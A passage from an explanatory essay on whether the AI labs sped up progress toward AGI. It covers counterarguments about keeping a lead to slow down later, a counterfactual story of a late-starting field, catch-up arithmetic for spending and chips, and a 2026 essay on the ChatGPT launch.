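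Even if the gap between language models and AGI is not fixed, this argument justifies GPT-3 better than ChatGPT. Another participant pointed out that researchers already had access to GPT-3's successors before ChatGPT came out and were doing good work on them. ChatGPT's release brought the models attention and hype but hardly changed what researchers could study.

People also disagree about what kind of safety research is likely to succeed. Some expect to make AI safe by testing and correcting real models, so extra years without models to test would help them little. Others think safety requires a theory that holds for any advanced AI, however people build it. They can use every year before AGI to work out that theory, including three extra years without language models. Each side tends to think the other's research is doomed, so they can agree on how much OpenAI sped up AI and still disagree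 completely about how much harm that did.

Alexander discusses three further arguments for losing time early to gain it later. He reconstructed them from debates he had heard, because OpenAI's statement contained only a brief defence of gradual change.

The first concerns the lead that careful developers have over careless ones. If the lead is two years, the careful developers can slow down for two years at any point before the others catch up. Waiting until just before AI becomes dangerous would let researchers spend those two years with the models that matter, instead of the fairly weak ones they would have if the slowdown came now. The careful developers should therefore keep racing for now. Alexander replied that no such lead had lasted. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, he wrote, so the race had only "moved everyone forward together".

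The second argument is that if researchers find the best methods early, further progress depends on building larger computers, which takes time and is hard to hide. If they don't, an AI somewhat smarter than people might find those methods itself and improve very quickly on the chips it already has. Researching hard now would therefore slow progress through the most dangerous stage. The third argument is that a weaker AI may do something frightening but limited, and that people would have longer to respond if this happened five years before superintelligence instead of five months.

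Alexander thought all three arguments relied on too many things going right later. Companies that had raced for years would have to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping, and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis. He added that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one model and wait for people to adjust before releasing the next, but OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 only a few months after ChatGPT.

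The events of 2026 are a first test of these plans, with mixed results. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of limited but frightening incident predicted in the third argument, and the heads of the leading American labs called for a slower pace afterwards. But Anthropic's first delay was only six weeks, so pauses have so far made up for very little of the time the labs removed.

### A late start and a fast finish

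The last argument against counting years is that a field that starts late can catch up. One defender of the labs has written a piece of fiction about such a history, in which Hassabis and Altman never hear from people worried about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies do most of the research. The transformer still comes out of work on machine translation, but nobody talks about general intelligence or sets out to build the largest possible model.

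In this scenario, cloud companies sell the first large language models to businesses as another service. Businesses use them to answer customers' questions and negotiate with suppliers, and the public notices them only in 2025. RLHF is rare because it is expensive and customers can filter out bad answers themselves. Hobbyists are the first to train models on much more text, and the large companies quietly copy them. By then chips are so much better that training a model as large as GPT-4 costs millions of dollars instead of more than a hundred million. Companies invest heavily, and by 2027 AI is nearly as advanced as a fast forecast predicts for our own world. Safety becomes urgent only after companies have handed much of the economy to systems that nobody understands.

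In this story, the labs brought early language models forward by several years but AGI hardly at all. The author says the story is not evidence, and offers it as a reply to critics who assume that without the labs, people would have had more time to solve problems they knew about. Its baseline also removes the whole safety movement, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened if only the three companies had been missing.

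Suppose spending on large models starts three years late but then grows at a continuous rate of 0.9 a year instead of 0.5, multiplying by about 2.5 each year instead of 1.6. It would catch up three years and nine months after it starts. Such growth is not absurd, since the largest companies' capital spending is set to almost double in 2026, but spending on large models would have to grow even faster than that for nearly four years.

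The late starters would also need enough chips. Chipmakers expanded because of the orders that followed ChatGPT, and in the quiet history those orders come years later. In the story, there are enough chips because the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other companies during the pandemic. Without that invented event, a chip shortage would probably slow the catch-up. Some of the delay would then last until AGI, although cheaper chips and better methods would still shorten it.

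The story's other claim is that people would have paid less attention to safety. In its favour, without the labs, the heads of leading AI companies would probably not have warned that their products might kill everyone, and such warnings make it easier for politicians to act. The industry's best-known spokespeople might have come from Meta and Nvidia and reassured the public instead. Critics reply that well-known scientists already knew the arguments about AI risk and began to take them seriously when they saw what the models could do. If so, without the labs they would still have raised the alarm at about the same stage of progress, but at a later date.

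*The ChatGPT Moment*, a 2026 essay, removes only the ChatGPT launch but expects a much bigger change than Christiano did. It argues that progress would have been slower and that the first AI product to catch the public's attention might have arrived "much later", perhaps as a robot instead of a chatbot. Meanwhile, companies and governments would have used AI to assess and monitor people who had never tried it. Safety research would also have had less support, the essay argues, because without an obvious threat it seems too abstract to compete for money and talent. This could all be true if every developer had kept its chatbot private for years, but withholding ChatGPT alone would not have caused that, because OpenAI had almost finished GPT-4 and Character's chatbot was already open to the public.
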